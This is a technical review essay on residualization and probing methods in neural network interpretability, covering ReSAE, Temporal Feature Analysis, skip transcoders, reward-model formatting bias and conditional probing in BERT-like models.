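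In SchNet, one of the models, the layer where geometry enters is known beforehand. The first layer gives each atom a vector that depends only on its element, and the second layer introduces the distances between atoms. The probe on the remainder explained none of the gap's variance at the first layer and 27% at the second, so the method identified the correct layer. This is an easy case because the average of the first-layer vectors is a linear function of the element fractions, so least squares can remove it completely.

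Steier's main check uses isomers, which are molecules with the same formula but different structures. The sample contains 38,784 isomer pairs. For each pair, Steier subtracted one molecule's remainder from the other's and trained a classifier to say which molecule has the larger gap. Accuracy ranged from 66.5% to 94.6% and was highest for PaiNN, a model trained to predict this gap. The composition part of the activation scored 52.5% for every model.

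This shows that geometry is readable, because two molecules with the same formula can't differ in composition. But it is no evidence that the subtraction worked. Isomers have the same six composition numbers, so the predicted part $p$ is the same for both and cancels:

$$r_i - r_j = (h_i - p) - (h_j - p) = h_i - h_j$$

The classifier would have received the same input if Steier had subtracted nothing. Similarly, the 52.5% scores are identical because the composition parts of two isomers differ by zero, so the classifier can only give the more common answer.

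A second check tested whether the remainder still contained information about composition. The target was average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Ridge probes explained essentially none of it, while boosted trees, a flexible nonlinear method, explained between 68% and 95%.

Steier considers the ridge result correct and the trees' result inflated, and recommends using only linear probes on remainders. But the ridge probe was almost certain to get the score it did, because average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element fractions, and least squares makes the remainder uncorrelated with each of them.

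The paper gives two explanations for the trees' success. The first is that the trees reconstruct the signal that the subtraction removed. The second is that the subtraction removed only the linear part of composition and left nonlinear functions of composition behind. The second is more convincing, because a probe can't reconstruct a quantity for new molecules unless the remainder contains information about it. If the second explanation is correct, the trees' score fairly measures something the ridge probe can't detect.

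Steier's own results support this. If the remainders contained no information about composition, no probe could explain more than 61% of the gap's variance, because composition explains the other 39%. Small neural-network probes explained 83% for the PaiNN model, 79% for ViSNet and 75% for a version of MACE. Steier attributes the improvement over ridge probes to geometry that only a nonlinear probe can read, but with scores above 61%, some of it must come from composition.

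### How subtraction can add information

Subtraction can also put information about the removed quantity into the remainder. In the complaints example, whether a sentence is a complaint (B) only roughly indicates whether it contains a harsh word (A). After subtraction, the remainder is 0.4 for a harsh complaint, 0.9 for a polite one, −0.6 for a harsh word without a complaint and −0.1 for neither. The remainder has zero correlation with A, but each value identifies one combination of A and B, so a nonlinear probe could recover A perfectly from the remainder, though not from B itself. This is because the researcher calculated the subtracted prediction from A.

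Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, measured an effect of this kind on real data. They took a model that scores whether one sentence follows from another and subtracted the part of its score predictable from the second sentence's wording alone. A linear probe could no longer recover the wording-based prediction from what remained, but a nonlinear probe recovered it better than before, with the probe's score rising from 0.58 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance.

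Steier's results don't show how much of the trees' success comes from composition that the subtraction failed to remove and how much from composition that it added. LEACE, an established method that removes a concept by projecting the activation, can't add anything because, once fitted, it uses only the activation. Steier used it with linear probes to confirm the ranking of the models. Running the trees on the same projected activations would show how much composition was already there.

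An SAE is nonlinear too, because of its threshold. Some features at layer 12 may therefore vary with a concept that layer 6 represents, even if the remainders at layer 12 have no correlation with that concept.

### Labels from running the code

Reward models score the answers of other AI models, and these scores can depend on superficial properties such as length. Weon and Kang tested whether residualization removes such a dependence without damaging the rest of the score. For each of 353 short programming problems, they prepared a correct solution and one with a small bug, each with and without comments, which don't affect what a program does. They checked every solution by running the problem's own tests.

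They described the formatting with nine features, such as the number of lines and the density of comments, then used cross-fitting to estimate the part of the reward that these features predict and subtracted it.

| Average difference in reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding comments to correct code | +0.083 | −0.041 |
| Adding comments to buggy code | +0.154 | +0.035 |
| Correct minus buggy, both without comments | +0.158 | +0.160 |
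| Correct minus buggy, both with comments | +0.087 | +0.084 |

The subtraction reduced the effect of comments by about 0.12 on both kinds of code. The remaining effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero but too uncertain to count as zero, so Weon and Kang call this a reduction rather than a removal. The difference between correct and buggy code changed by less than 0.01. The reward model scored an uncommented correct solution above a commented buggy one 50.7% of the time before the subtraction and 58.6% afterwards.

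The drop in the comment effect is the real finding, because the stable correctness margins follow from the design, as Weon and Kang point out. The correct and buggy solutions have identical formatting in 341 of 353 pairs and almost identical formatting in the rest, so the method subtracts nearly the same amount from both. As with Steier's isomers, the comparison would have changed little however good or bad the correction was.

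The correction also failed to generalize to other styles of comment. Weon and Kang wrote comments in three new styles and applied the correction without refitting it. On correct code, the effect of the first style went from −0.159 to +0.195, so the correction overshot. The second shrank from −1.150 to −0.185. The third roughly doubled in size, from −0.340 to −0.695. An affine map between layers could fail in the same way. If researchers fit it on general text and then apply it to source code, some of the features active on the code may reflect only the map's errors.

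A weaker first stage gave worse results even on the original style. Correcting for length alone increased the effect of adding comments to correct code from +0.083 to +0.620. The reward model gave higher scores to explanatory blocks of text and lower scores to single comment lines, and no correction based only on length could account for both.

### When the predictable part is also the intended part

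Ordinary data rarely have this balance. In another test, Weon and Kang used passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and a model that scores how well each sentence answers a question. The surface features included the sentence's length, its wording and how many words it shares with the question. Weon and Kang measured agreement with human annotations as the probability that a sentence containing the answer scores higher than one that doesn't.

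After the subtraction, this agreement fell from 0.932 to 0.836 over all sentences but rose from 0.706 to 0.882 on the subset where a predictor using only surface features was wrong. Agreement over the full data got worse in every dataset where agreement on the subset improved. The adjusted scores were also worse at ranking the candidate sentences for a single question.

The improvement on the subset is weak evidence that the score is better. The subset consists of the cases in which surface features point the wrong way, so subtracting them tends to help there whether or not the score relied on them. Weon and Kang show this with a simulated score that doesn't depend on the surface feature. Subtracting the feature still raised agreement on the subset from 0.903 to 0.987, but it lowered overall agreement from 0.973 to 0.748.

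Their algebra shows why. Let $c$ be the quality that a score $s$ should measure and $a$ a surface feature, each with variance 1, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them:

$$s = \gamma c + \beta a + \varepsilon$$

The best linear prediction of $s$ from $a$ is $(\gamma\rho + \beta)a$. Subtracting it leaves

$$\gamma(c - \rho a) + \varepsilon$$

The term $\beta a$ is the score's actual reliance on the surface feature, and removing it is the purpose of the exercise. But the subtraction also removes $\gamma\rho a$, the part of the intended quality that the surface feature happens to predict. With the values from their main simulation ($\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 1.2$ and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3), the correlations are:

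| $\rho$ | Original score with intended quality | Remainder with intended quality | Remainder with surface feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0 |

Residualization turns a mediocre score into a very good one when the two are unrelated, but it ruins a very good score when their correlation is 0.9. The last column is zero in every row, so a researcher can't tell these cases apart by checking only that the unwanted correlation is gone. To show that the remainder measures the intended quality, the researcher needs separate evidence about that quality, such as the results of running the code.

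Weon and Kang also produced the harmful case with real programs. They asked three Claude models to rate the solutions to the same 353 problems. On a balanced sample, formatting explained none of the variance in the ratings. They then chose which solutions to include so that comments increasingly accompanied correct code. When every correct solution had comments and no buggy one did, formatting explained between 31% and 71% of the variance, depending on the model, although the individual ratings had not changed. Subtracting the predictable part reduced how often the correct solution was rated higher, from 98% to 71% for Claude Opus 5 and from 94% to 61% for Claude Sonnet 5.

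The same thing can happen between layers. In an earlier example, layer 12 computes a text's language independently, even though layer 6 already represents it. The remainder at layer 12 then contains little information about the language.

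## Dictionaries that learn the predictable part along with the rest

Both ReSAE methods fit their prediction first and leave it fixed while the SAE trains. Researchers can also train the prediction and the sparse features together under a single loss, and then study both parts. The two procedures can give features with different meanings, even when they reconstruct the activations equally well.

### One loss for both parts

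Let $s$ be what the sparse features contribute to the reconstruction of a later activation $h_2$. Two-stage training fixes $W^*$, the least-squares map from the earlier activation $h_1$, and trains $s$ on the remainder. Joint training minimises

$$\|h_2 - (Wh_1 + c) - s\|^2 + \lambda\cdot(\text{size of } s)$$

over the map and the features at the same time.

If $s$ were an ordinary regression with no sparsity penalty, both choices would give the same coefficients by the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, provided that the researcher also residualized the other predictors on $h_1$. A sparse code can't meet that condition, because subtracting a prediction from it would make most of its zeros nonzero.

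For any given $s$, the best map is

$$W = W^* - W_s$$

where $W_s$ is the slope of the least-squares prediction of $s$ from $h_1$. The two procedures therefore arrive at the same map only if the features' contribution is uncorrelated with $h_1$. Otherwise the squared error determines only the sum $W + W_s$, and the sparsity penalty influences how training divides it.

In the complaints example, the least-squares map predicts complaints (B) from harsh words (A) with a weight of 0.5. Suppose the reconstruction has to be exact and the penalty counts active entries:

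| Weight from A to B | What the features have to mark | Active entries per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every complaint | 200 |
| 0.5 | Every complaint, and every harsh word without a complaint | 280 |
| 1 | Complaints without a harsh word, and harsh words without a complaint | 160 |

Two-stage training ends up with the row that has the highest count. Joint training would produce a weight of 1, so the map would predict a complaint from every harsh word and the features would mark only the exceptions. If 40% of sentences with a harsh word were complaints instead of 60%, the counts would be 160 for a weight of 0, 200 for a weight of 1 and 280 for any weight in between. Joint training would then produce a weight of 0, and the feature would mean "complaint" in the ordinary sense. Joint training can restore a feature's ordinary meaning or move the feature further from it, depending on how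 often the concepts occur together.

### Temporal Feature Analysis

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses joint training to predict activations from earlier tokens at the same layer, whereas layer ReSAE predicts them from an earlier layer at the same token. The paper starts from the fact that an ordinary SAE's loss is a sum over tokens, with no term that connects tokens to each other. In Bayesian terms, this assumes that the codes for different tokens are independent. But in Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, a combination of the preceding 500 activations could explain up to 80% of an activation's variance.

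Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, gives each activation $x_t$ two codes that share one dictionary $D$. An attention layer compares the current activation with the preceding ones and takes a weighted average of their encoded versions. That average is the predictable code $z_{p,t}$. The novel code comes from what is left:

$$z_{n,t} = \sigma\big(D^{\top}(x_t - Dz_{p,t})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ keeps only the largest entries. Training minimises

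$$\|x_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})\|^2 + \lambda\cdot(\text{size of } z_{n,t})$$

averaged over tokens. Only the novel code has to be sparse.

"Predictable" is a slightly misleading name, because the attention layer uses the current activation as its query, which determines which earlier tokens get the most weight. Suppose a text switches at random between two topics, which the activations represent as +1 and −1. Before the current token arrives, the best forecast is 0, which explains none of the variance. The attention layer uses the current activation, so it can look up an earlier token on the same topic and get the value right every time. The predictable part is therefore whatever the model can express through earlier tokens, including some things that nobody could have forecast from them. The 80% figure needs the same qualification, since it also uses the current activation to choose the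 best combination.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) renamed the method "Temporal SAE" in the conference version of their paper. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues use nearly the same name in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) for a different method, which reserves some features for high-level information and trains them to stay similar across nearby tokens.

### How the two parts divide an activation

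On a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the full method explained about as much variance as a BatchTopK SAE. The two parts contributed very differently:

| | Stories | Web text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable part's share of the norm | 76% | 80% | 74% |
| Variance explained by the predictable part alone | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Variance explained by the novel part alone | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Both parts together | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
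| BatchTopK SAE | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Predictor trained without a novel part | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

A part of a vector that hardly changes can make up most of the vector's norm (its length) but explain little of its variance. For example, if a coordinate is always 9 or 11, a constant 10 supplies nearly all of its size and none of its variance. Lubana and colleagues explain the gap similarly, saying that the slow-moving part dominates measures of average error, whereas variance depends on how much the values change.

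In the last row, the same kind of predictor explained more than twice as much variance when it had to reconstruct the activations by itself as it did when trained jointly. A two-stage method would have subtracted everything the stand-alone predictor explained before training any features. Joint training apparently left more than half of that variance to the novel part, so a feature there may represent something that the context could have predicted.

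The split also depends on how training goes. The novel part dominates early because reconstructing an activation is easier than predicting it. The predictable part normally takes over later. In some runs on Llama, the novel part suddenly took over again and made the predictor useless. Replacing the TopK rule for the novel code with BatchTopK fixed this. At a deeper Llama layer, about 81% of the way through the network, the novel part still explained most of the signal. Lubana and colleagues suspect that deep layers discard context they no longer need for the next token, but competition between the two parts could also produce this result.

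They suggest ending the competition by splitting the loss, with one term that scores the predictable part alone and another that scores the novel part on what remains:

$$\|x_t - Dz_{p,t}\|^2 + \|(x_t - Dz_{p,t}) - Dz_{n,t}\|^2$$

If the second term could not influence the predictor, this would be two-stage training again.

### Structure in the predictable part

To find out what each part represents, Lubana and colleagues treated the activations over a story as a signal in time and split it into slow and fast components with equal energy. They then compared the similarities among tokens in each component with those in each code. A score of 1 means the two patterns of similarity are identical.

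| | Slow component | Fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

They also had GPT-5 write 50 stories that shift abruptly between events and mark where each event began and ended. Predictable codes were much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. Novel codes and ordinary SAE codes generally showed low similarity in both cases. When the researchers clustered the tokens of a children's story, the predictable codes formed groups that roughly matched its events, while the SAE codes grouped repeated words, such as every "and", wherever they occurred.

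Some of this follows from the design. A weighted average of earlier tokens changes slowly if the weights do, and neighbouring tokens have nearly the same history to average over. But the design probably doesn't explain all of it, because the predictor trained without a novel part has the same attention layer and its event structure was less clear.

In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a linear probe to identify the current subject from an ordinary SAE's features in Gemma-2-2B. The probe scored 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they replaced each feature's strength with a running average over earlier tokens, the score rose to 0.91. Although they ran the experiment for another purpose, it shows that averaging can bring out a passage's topic without any learned prediction, so the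 story tests need a running-average baseline.

The garden-path test is harder to interpret. In "The old man the boat", readers first take "man" as a noun, but it is the verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". They expected a code that reflects the correct reading to have the same verb-subject similarity in both sets, and a verb-object similarity higher than that. The predictable code met both expectations. Its verb-subject similarity was 0.47 in one set and 0.44 in the other, compared with −0.06 and 0.29 for the novel code. Its verb-object similarity was 0.85 and 0.79.

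They conclude that the method correctly parses these sentences, which seems too strong. Gemma computes its activation at "man" before it reads "the boat", so that activation can't depend on the words that settle the ambiguity. The object's predictable code is an average over earlier tokens, including the verb, so it should be similar to the verb's code however the model reads the sentence. A code that ignored grammar could also give the same similarity in both sets. And the BatchTopK SAE's verb-object similarity was 0.77 in both sets, so that result isn't specific to the predictable part.

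In another test, Lubana and colleagues placed nine unrelated words on a 3-by-3 grid and gave Gemma a random walk across it, so only the context revealed which words were neighbours. They then edited the last token's activation to match a different position on the grid. Edits using the predictable code changed the model's next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine positions. Edits using the novel code also worked for two of those four, and edits using ordinary SAE codes had essentially no effect. This is modest evidence that the model uses some of the structure in the predictable part.

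A researcher who kept only the novel part would lose much of the information about topic and event. The language of a text also changes slowly. After the first few words of a Portuguese article, the language is predictable from earlier tokens, so I expect most of "Portuguese" to be in the predictable part. A novel feature that looked like "Portuguese" might respond mainly where the language begins or changes. Lubana and colleagues did not test this.

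The predictable part is interpretable in a different way from ordinary features. When Luo and colleagues trained the method on Gemma-2-2B, the combined code had about 3,700 nonzero entries per token, only 20 of them from the novel code. That is too many to label a token by reading them. But Lubana and colleagues found that the predictable codes vary along only about 20 to 30 effective dimensions, compared with about 400 for the novel codes, and they studied the predictable codes using maps of similarity between tokens. The two codes also came to use mostly separate dictionary entries, about 2,000 for the predictable code and 8,000 for the novel one, although the loss did not require this.

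Luo and colleagues got worse reconstructions from Temporal Feature Analysis than its inventors did. With each method trained on the same number of tokens, Temporal Feature Analysis explained 0.62 of the variance in Gemma-2-2B, against 0.73 for a BatchTopK SAE. Its novel features also scored lower on an automated interpretability test (0.78 against 0.87), and its attention layer added about 1.07 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues were comparing it with their own rival method and may not have used the best settings for Temporal Feature Analysis.

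### Learning persistence jointly or afterwards

That rival method, the Persistent SAE, allows a more direct comparison of joint and two-stage training. Each feature $j$ has a state that combines its own past with its current activity $a_j$:

$$\text{state}_j(t) = \lambda_j\,\text{state}_j(t-1) + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j(t)$$

The decoder rebuilds the activation from these states. $\lambda_j$ is a learned number between 0 and 1, not the weight of a sparsity penalty. A feature with a high $\lambda_j$ changes slowly, and one with a low $\lambda_j$ mostly follows the current token.

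Luo and colleagues trained the features and their $\lambda_j$ together, then compared the result with a BatchTopK SAE whose encoder they froze before fitting the $\lambda_j$. Both versions explained 0.73 of the variance in Gemma-2-2B, but they organised the information differently:

| Features available to the subject probe | Trained jointly | $\lambda_j$ fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest 1% | 0.80 | 0.55–0.56 |
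| All | 0.83 | 0.81 |

When the probe uses all the features, it does about equally well in either version. Joint training concentrates the subject in a few slow features, whereas a frozen encoder can only add memory to features that it learned for single tokens. The reconstructions show no difference between the two versions.

Here the dictionary comes first and the temporal part second, the reverse of ReSAE's order. Luo and colleagues also fitted the later version's $\lambda_j$ on only 890,000 tokens. The experiment shows that equal explained variance doesn't guarantee similar features, but it doesn't measure how much layer ReSAE would change if its maps and dictionaries were trained together.

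### Skip transcoders

The skip transcoder, the transcoder with a direct linear path that Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose propose in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, comes closer to that case. For a feed-forward network's input $x$, it predicts the output as

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

The first term is a sparse code with its decoder. $W_{\text{skip}}$ is a linear bypass with no sparsity limit. Both $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ start at zero and $b_2$ starts at the average output, so the model initially outputs that average for every input. Training then updates the sparse features and the bypass together.

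For the interpretability scores, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature from 40 examples of text that activated it. In the detection test, the same model used the explanation to judge which new texts would activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, it judged whether highlighted tokens were the ones that did so. The percentages below are for 32 active features per token:

| Model | Test | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
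|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Detection | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Pythia-160M | Fuzzing | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Detection | 71.7 | – | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Fuzzing | 77.2 | – | 85.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Detection | 75.8 | – | 79.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Fuzzing | 80.5 | – | 84.6 |

The Pythia rows show that most of the improvement over SAEs comes from predicting the output from the input, and only 1 to 2 points come from the bypass. The bypass has a larger effect on accuracy. At layer 4 of Pythia-160M, it raised explained variance from 74.3% to 87.4%, halving the unexplained variance. Sparse probing scores also rose at five of the six layers tested, so the features still carried readable properties.

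By the equation for joint training, the bypass learns the linear trend in whatever the features leave over, $W^* - W_s$, rather than the linear part of the whole network. Features whose strengths rise with the input still have a linear trend of their own, and the bypass adjusts to it. Paulo and colleagues believe that the bypass saves the features from reproducing the linear part of the computation, which therefore seems only partly right.

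A skip-transcoder feature also differs from a layer ReSAE feature in that its encoder reads the full input, with nothing subtracted, so two tokens with the same input always activate the same features. The qualification applies to the feature's effect, because its decoder direction describes what to add to the bypass's output. Suppose a feature is active on complaints and the bypass already produces part of the "complaint" direction from harsh words. The label "complaint" could then correctly describe when the feature is active, while the feature's decoder direction would understate how much "complaint" the network writes. The detection and fuzzing tests can't reveal this, because they check only when a feature is active.

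Researchers could measure the difference by fitting an affine approximation of the feed-forward network first, training the sparse features on what the approximation leaves unexplained, and comparing the result with the jointly trained version. Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing the bypass with such an approximation. The experiment would also be relevant to layers, because adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$ turns a skip transcoder into a model of the residual stream after the feed-forward network. This gives the skip transcoder the same form as layer ReSAE and leaves its features unchanged.

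## Where probes and removal experiments place a concept

Researchers assigned concepts to layers long before anyone trained a dictionary on remainders. They mostly used probes, and later also removed a property from an activation and measured how the output changed. Many of these methods compare a layer with something earlier, so the researcher has to decide what counts as already known, as they would when choosing a first stage.

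### A pipeline in BERT

Much of this work follows *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). BERT is an early transformer that reads a whole sentence at once and learns by filling in hidden words. Tenney and colleagues trained probes on its 24-layer version for eight linguistic tasks, such as identifying a word's part of speech or deciding whether two phrases refer to the same person.

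They did not want to rely on single-layer probes, because information about a phrase can be spread over several layers and later layers may discard it. They gave each probe a weighted sum of layers instead:

$$h = \gamma\sum_{l=0}^{L} s_l\,h_l$$

Layer 0 is the embedding, the vector the model looks up for each word piece before using any context. The weights $s_l$ are positive, add up to 1, and are learned along with the probe. Their centre of gravity, $\sum_l l\,s_l$, is the average layer the probe uses.

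The second measure, cumulative scoring, uses a series of probes. The first receives only layer 0, the next receives layers 0 and 1, and so on. A layer's credit is the improvement in F1 when it joins:

$$\Delta_l = \text{Score}(0,\dots,l) - \text{Score}(0,\dots,l-1), \qquad \text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{l\ge1} l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_{l\ge1}\Delta_l}$$

This closely resembles sequential sums of squares with the layers in forward order, except that the probe receives one weighted mixture of the layers instead of all of them side by side. Because the weights are positive, the mixture can't subtract layer 6 from layer 12 to isolate what changed between them.

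The expected layer is also easy to misread. If a score rises by 0.10 at layer 1, 0.05 at layer 4 and 0.05 at layer 20, the expected layer is 6.5, even though the score didn't rise near that layer. The formula also leaves out layer 0, where 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct, so for that task the expected layer describes only the minority of words that need context.

On both measures, part of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. That is roughly the order in which older language-processing software handled these tasks. But the two measures differed on the layers for many tasks, with the largest gains in layers 1 to 7 and the learned weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20.

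Tenney and colleagues explain the early gains by saying that a probe can guess many easy cases from shallow statistics and needs later layers only for the hard ones. They also found that the largest weights tend to fall on or just after the last layers that improve the score. Gains therefore seem to mark where information first becomes available, while large weights mark where it is most useful to the probe, which may be well after most of it is available.

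The order holds only on average. In a sentence about a player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They relabelled it as an organisation (the sports team) only after identifying it as the thing being "smoked". The network resolved a task that usually comes later first, then used the result to revise an earlier one.

### A less tidy order

In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) repeated the experiment with a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, each with 12 layers. The order of tasks was roughly the same, but the multilingual model's weights peaked earlier on every task.

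De Vries and colleagues also trained single-layer probes, whose scores sometimes fell at a layer where the cumulative score rose. They think the model discards some information there to make room for new information. A researcher with only single-layer scores would conclude that such a layer contributed nothing. The cumulative scores are also noisy. A few fell when a layer was added, which can happen only if the probe overfits.

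Part of speech does not belong to a single layer either. All 26 single-layer probes, 13 for each model, were correct on the same 85% of the test words. On the other 1,720 words, accuracy for small fixed classes such as determiners and pronouns rose until about the sixth layer and then levelled off. Accuracy for verbs kept rising for longer than accuracy for nouns, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in later layers. An overall peak for part of speech averages over these different curves.

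*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) describes a more basic problem with the mixing weights, which is that they depend partly on the length of each layer's vectors. In XLNet, a relative of BERT, the vectors at layer 0 are much shorter than those at other layers. If they were a tenth as long, they would need ten times the weight to have the same influence on the probe. An earlier study found large weights at XLNet's layer 0 and concluded that the model relied heavily on its input embeddings for coreference, but those weights may only have compensated for the short vectors.

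Fayyaz and colleagues used description length instead. They counted the bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits required to learn the probe, and compared this with sending the labels directly. By this measure, linguistic information is found in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later layers in ELECTRA, a third model of the same family. They suspect that the training task explains the difference. BERT and XLNet have to recover the original words at the end, which may push more abstract information out of the last layers, whereas ELECTRA learns to detect words that have been replaced.

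Their summary statistic weights each layer by how readable the property is there, not by how much information about the property the layer adds. If the property were equally readable in all 13 layers, numbered 0 to 12, the statistic would be 6, even if the embedding had supplied all of that information.

### Holding the word fixed

Suppose a layer's activations keep a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. They still encode that "run" is a noun in a particular sentence, but no longer that "the" is a determiner. Most words are unambiguous, so a part-of-speech probe would score lower on these activations than on the embeddings. The usual comparison subtracts the embedding's score from the layer's score, so it would give a negative number even though the layer holds exactly the information that required context.

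Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes:

$$\text{conditional gain} = \text{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \text{Perf}([B;0])$$

Here $B$ is the baseline, $\phi$ is the layer's activation, and the semicolon joins two vectors end to end. The zeros only keep the inputs the same size. If performance is measured by cross entropy, the gain estimates

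$$I_V(\phi\to Y\mid B) = H_V(Y\mid B) - H_V(Y\mid B,\phi)$$

where $H_V$ is the lowest cross entropy that any probe in the family $V$ can achieve when predicting the property $Y$. The choice of $V$ is part of the definition, as the type of predictor is for a remainder. Hewitt and colleagues used affine probes followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

They first tested ELMo, an older model with one embedding layer and two layers that use context. The figures are in bits, with the embedding as the baseline:

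| Property | Usual comparison, layer 1 / layer 2 | Conditional gain, layer 1 / layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.13 |

For part of speech, half of the drop between the layers disappears when both probes are given the embedding, though the absolute differences are small. For sentiment at layer 1, the conditional gain is lower than the usual one, which should be impossible in theory because a probe can ignore the baseline. Differences of about 0.01 bits are therefore probably estimation error.

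The pattern was similar in RoBERTa, a BERT-like model with 12 layers. By the usual comparison, part-of-speech information decayed in the later layers, but the conditional gain stayed high much deeper into the network. The decay was therefore in the information that the word itself already supplied. The differences between layers also shrank for grammatical relations, but the curves for named entities and sentiment did not change.

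Conditional probing is closely related to residualization. With least-squares probes, adding the later layer to a probe on the earlier layer explains exactly as much extra variance as a probe on the remainder alone. In the complaints example, harsh words at the earlier layer predict 25% of the variance in complaints, and both methods attribute the other 75% to the later layer.

The two methods can give different results for the classification probes that most researchers use. In that example, the remainder is positive on every complaint and negative on everything else, so a logistic probe on the remainder alone can identify complaints perfectly. It recovers all 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether a sentence is a complaint, which would suggest that the layer adds the whole concept. But harsh words already supply 0.15 bits, so the conditional gain is 0.57 bits. To measure how much a layer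 adds to a labelled concept, a researcher is therefore better off leaving the activation intact and giving the probe both layers.

### What newer baselines hold fixed

Hewitt and colleagues use a single word's embedding as their baseline. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of baseline matters. They wrote pairs of short passages with matching sentence structure, only one of which expressed a concept such as ambition, and trained linear probes on Llama-3-8B.

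At layer 0, a probe that read only the last token scored close to 50%, the rate for guessing, because one word carries little information about a passage. A probe on the average of all the input embeddings, which ignores word order, scored 87%. At layer 15, a probe on the last token alone scored 91%. The network therefore seems to add about 41 percentage points over the last word, but only 4 over the averaged embeddings. The conditional gain, meaning what layer 15 adds to a probe that already has the averaged embeddings, could be larger than 4 points, because the two probes may be right about different passages.

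The bag of words worked only on short texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues also wrote 32-sentence stories in which ambition appears in just two sentences. Probe scores on the last token's activation at layer 13 rose and fell with the concept, but a running average over all tokens diluted the signal until this pattern disappeared. The averages were also taken at layer 13, so the experiment shows a weakness of averaging more than of the embeddings.

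Other recent methods look for the layer where a concept forms, because a high probe score may only show that the stream has retained the concept from an earlier layer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* defines a "belief point" as the layer, among those with near-peak accuracy, where the average probe score on positive examples rises most steeply. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the belief point is layer 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for reasoning and 14 for truthfulness.

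The paper's plots subtract the layer-0 score from every layer's score. This shifts the whole curve by the same amount, so it can't change which step is steepest. As defined, the score also isn't divided by the length of the activation. If Gemma's residual stream grows with depth, as Llama's does, the score could rise at late layers without any new information about the concept.

The belief point for toxicity is layer 22, but a probe could read toxicity from the early layers. Two features in the first layer that respond to insults carry most of the signal that predicts the probe's score. Layer 22 may therefore be where the model amplifies toxicity rather than where it detects it. The method also gives a belief point when the probe finds little signal. In Llama 3.2 1B, the belief point for truthfulness is layer 1, where the probe's accuracy is 55%.

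Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, replaces the single layer with a range. For two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without, the separation at layer $l$ is the distance between their average activations, divided by a measure of the spread within each set:

$$S(l) = \frac{\|\bar h_A^{(l)} - \bar h_B^{(l)}\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A^{(l)} + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B^{(l)}\big)}}$$

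Here $\bar h$ is a set's average activation and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is its total variance. A zone runs from one low point of the separation curve to the next, with a peak in between. A "velocity" measures how fast separation changes. Across 35 models and seven concepts, each concept had an average of 2.2 zones per model. In Pythia-1.4B, for instance, separation for temporal order peaks at layers 4 and 12.

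In models where a concept has two peaks, the directions that separate the texts usually differ between the peaks, with average cosines between 0.12 and 0.41. This is evidence against assigning a concept to one layer, but the difference could come from two distinct representations or from one direction that rotates gradually. If the rotation is the same on every token, the second peak would not appear as new in the remainder.

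The zones are a weak guide to where anything happens, since they cover every layer by construction. Henry also specified seven predictions in advance, and none was confirmed. One was that concepts would follow a consistent order of depth across models. On the same data, the median rank correlation with the average order was 0.05 when Henry chose each concept's main zone by a composite score, and 0.43 when he chose it by the tallest peak. The first version of the paper reported 0.47, which Henry could not reproduce in the revision.

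These methods hold quite different things fixed:

| Method | What earns no credit |
|---|---|
| Cumulative scoring | Whatever a probe can read from a weighted sum of all earlier layers |
| Conditional probing, as used on RoBERTa | What the word's own embedding reveals about the property |
| Comparison with averaged embeddings | The accuracy possible from the passage's words without their order |
| Belief point | A score that stays level, whatever information lies behind it |
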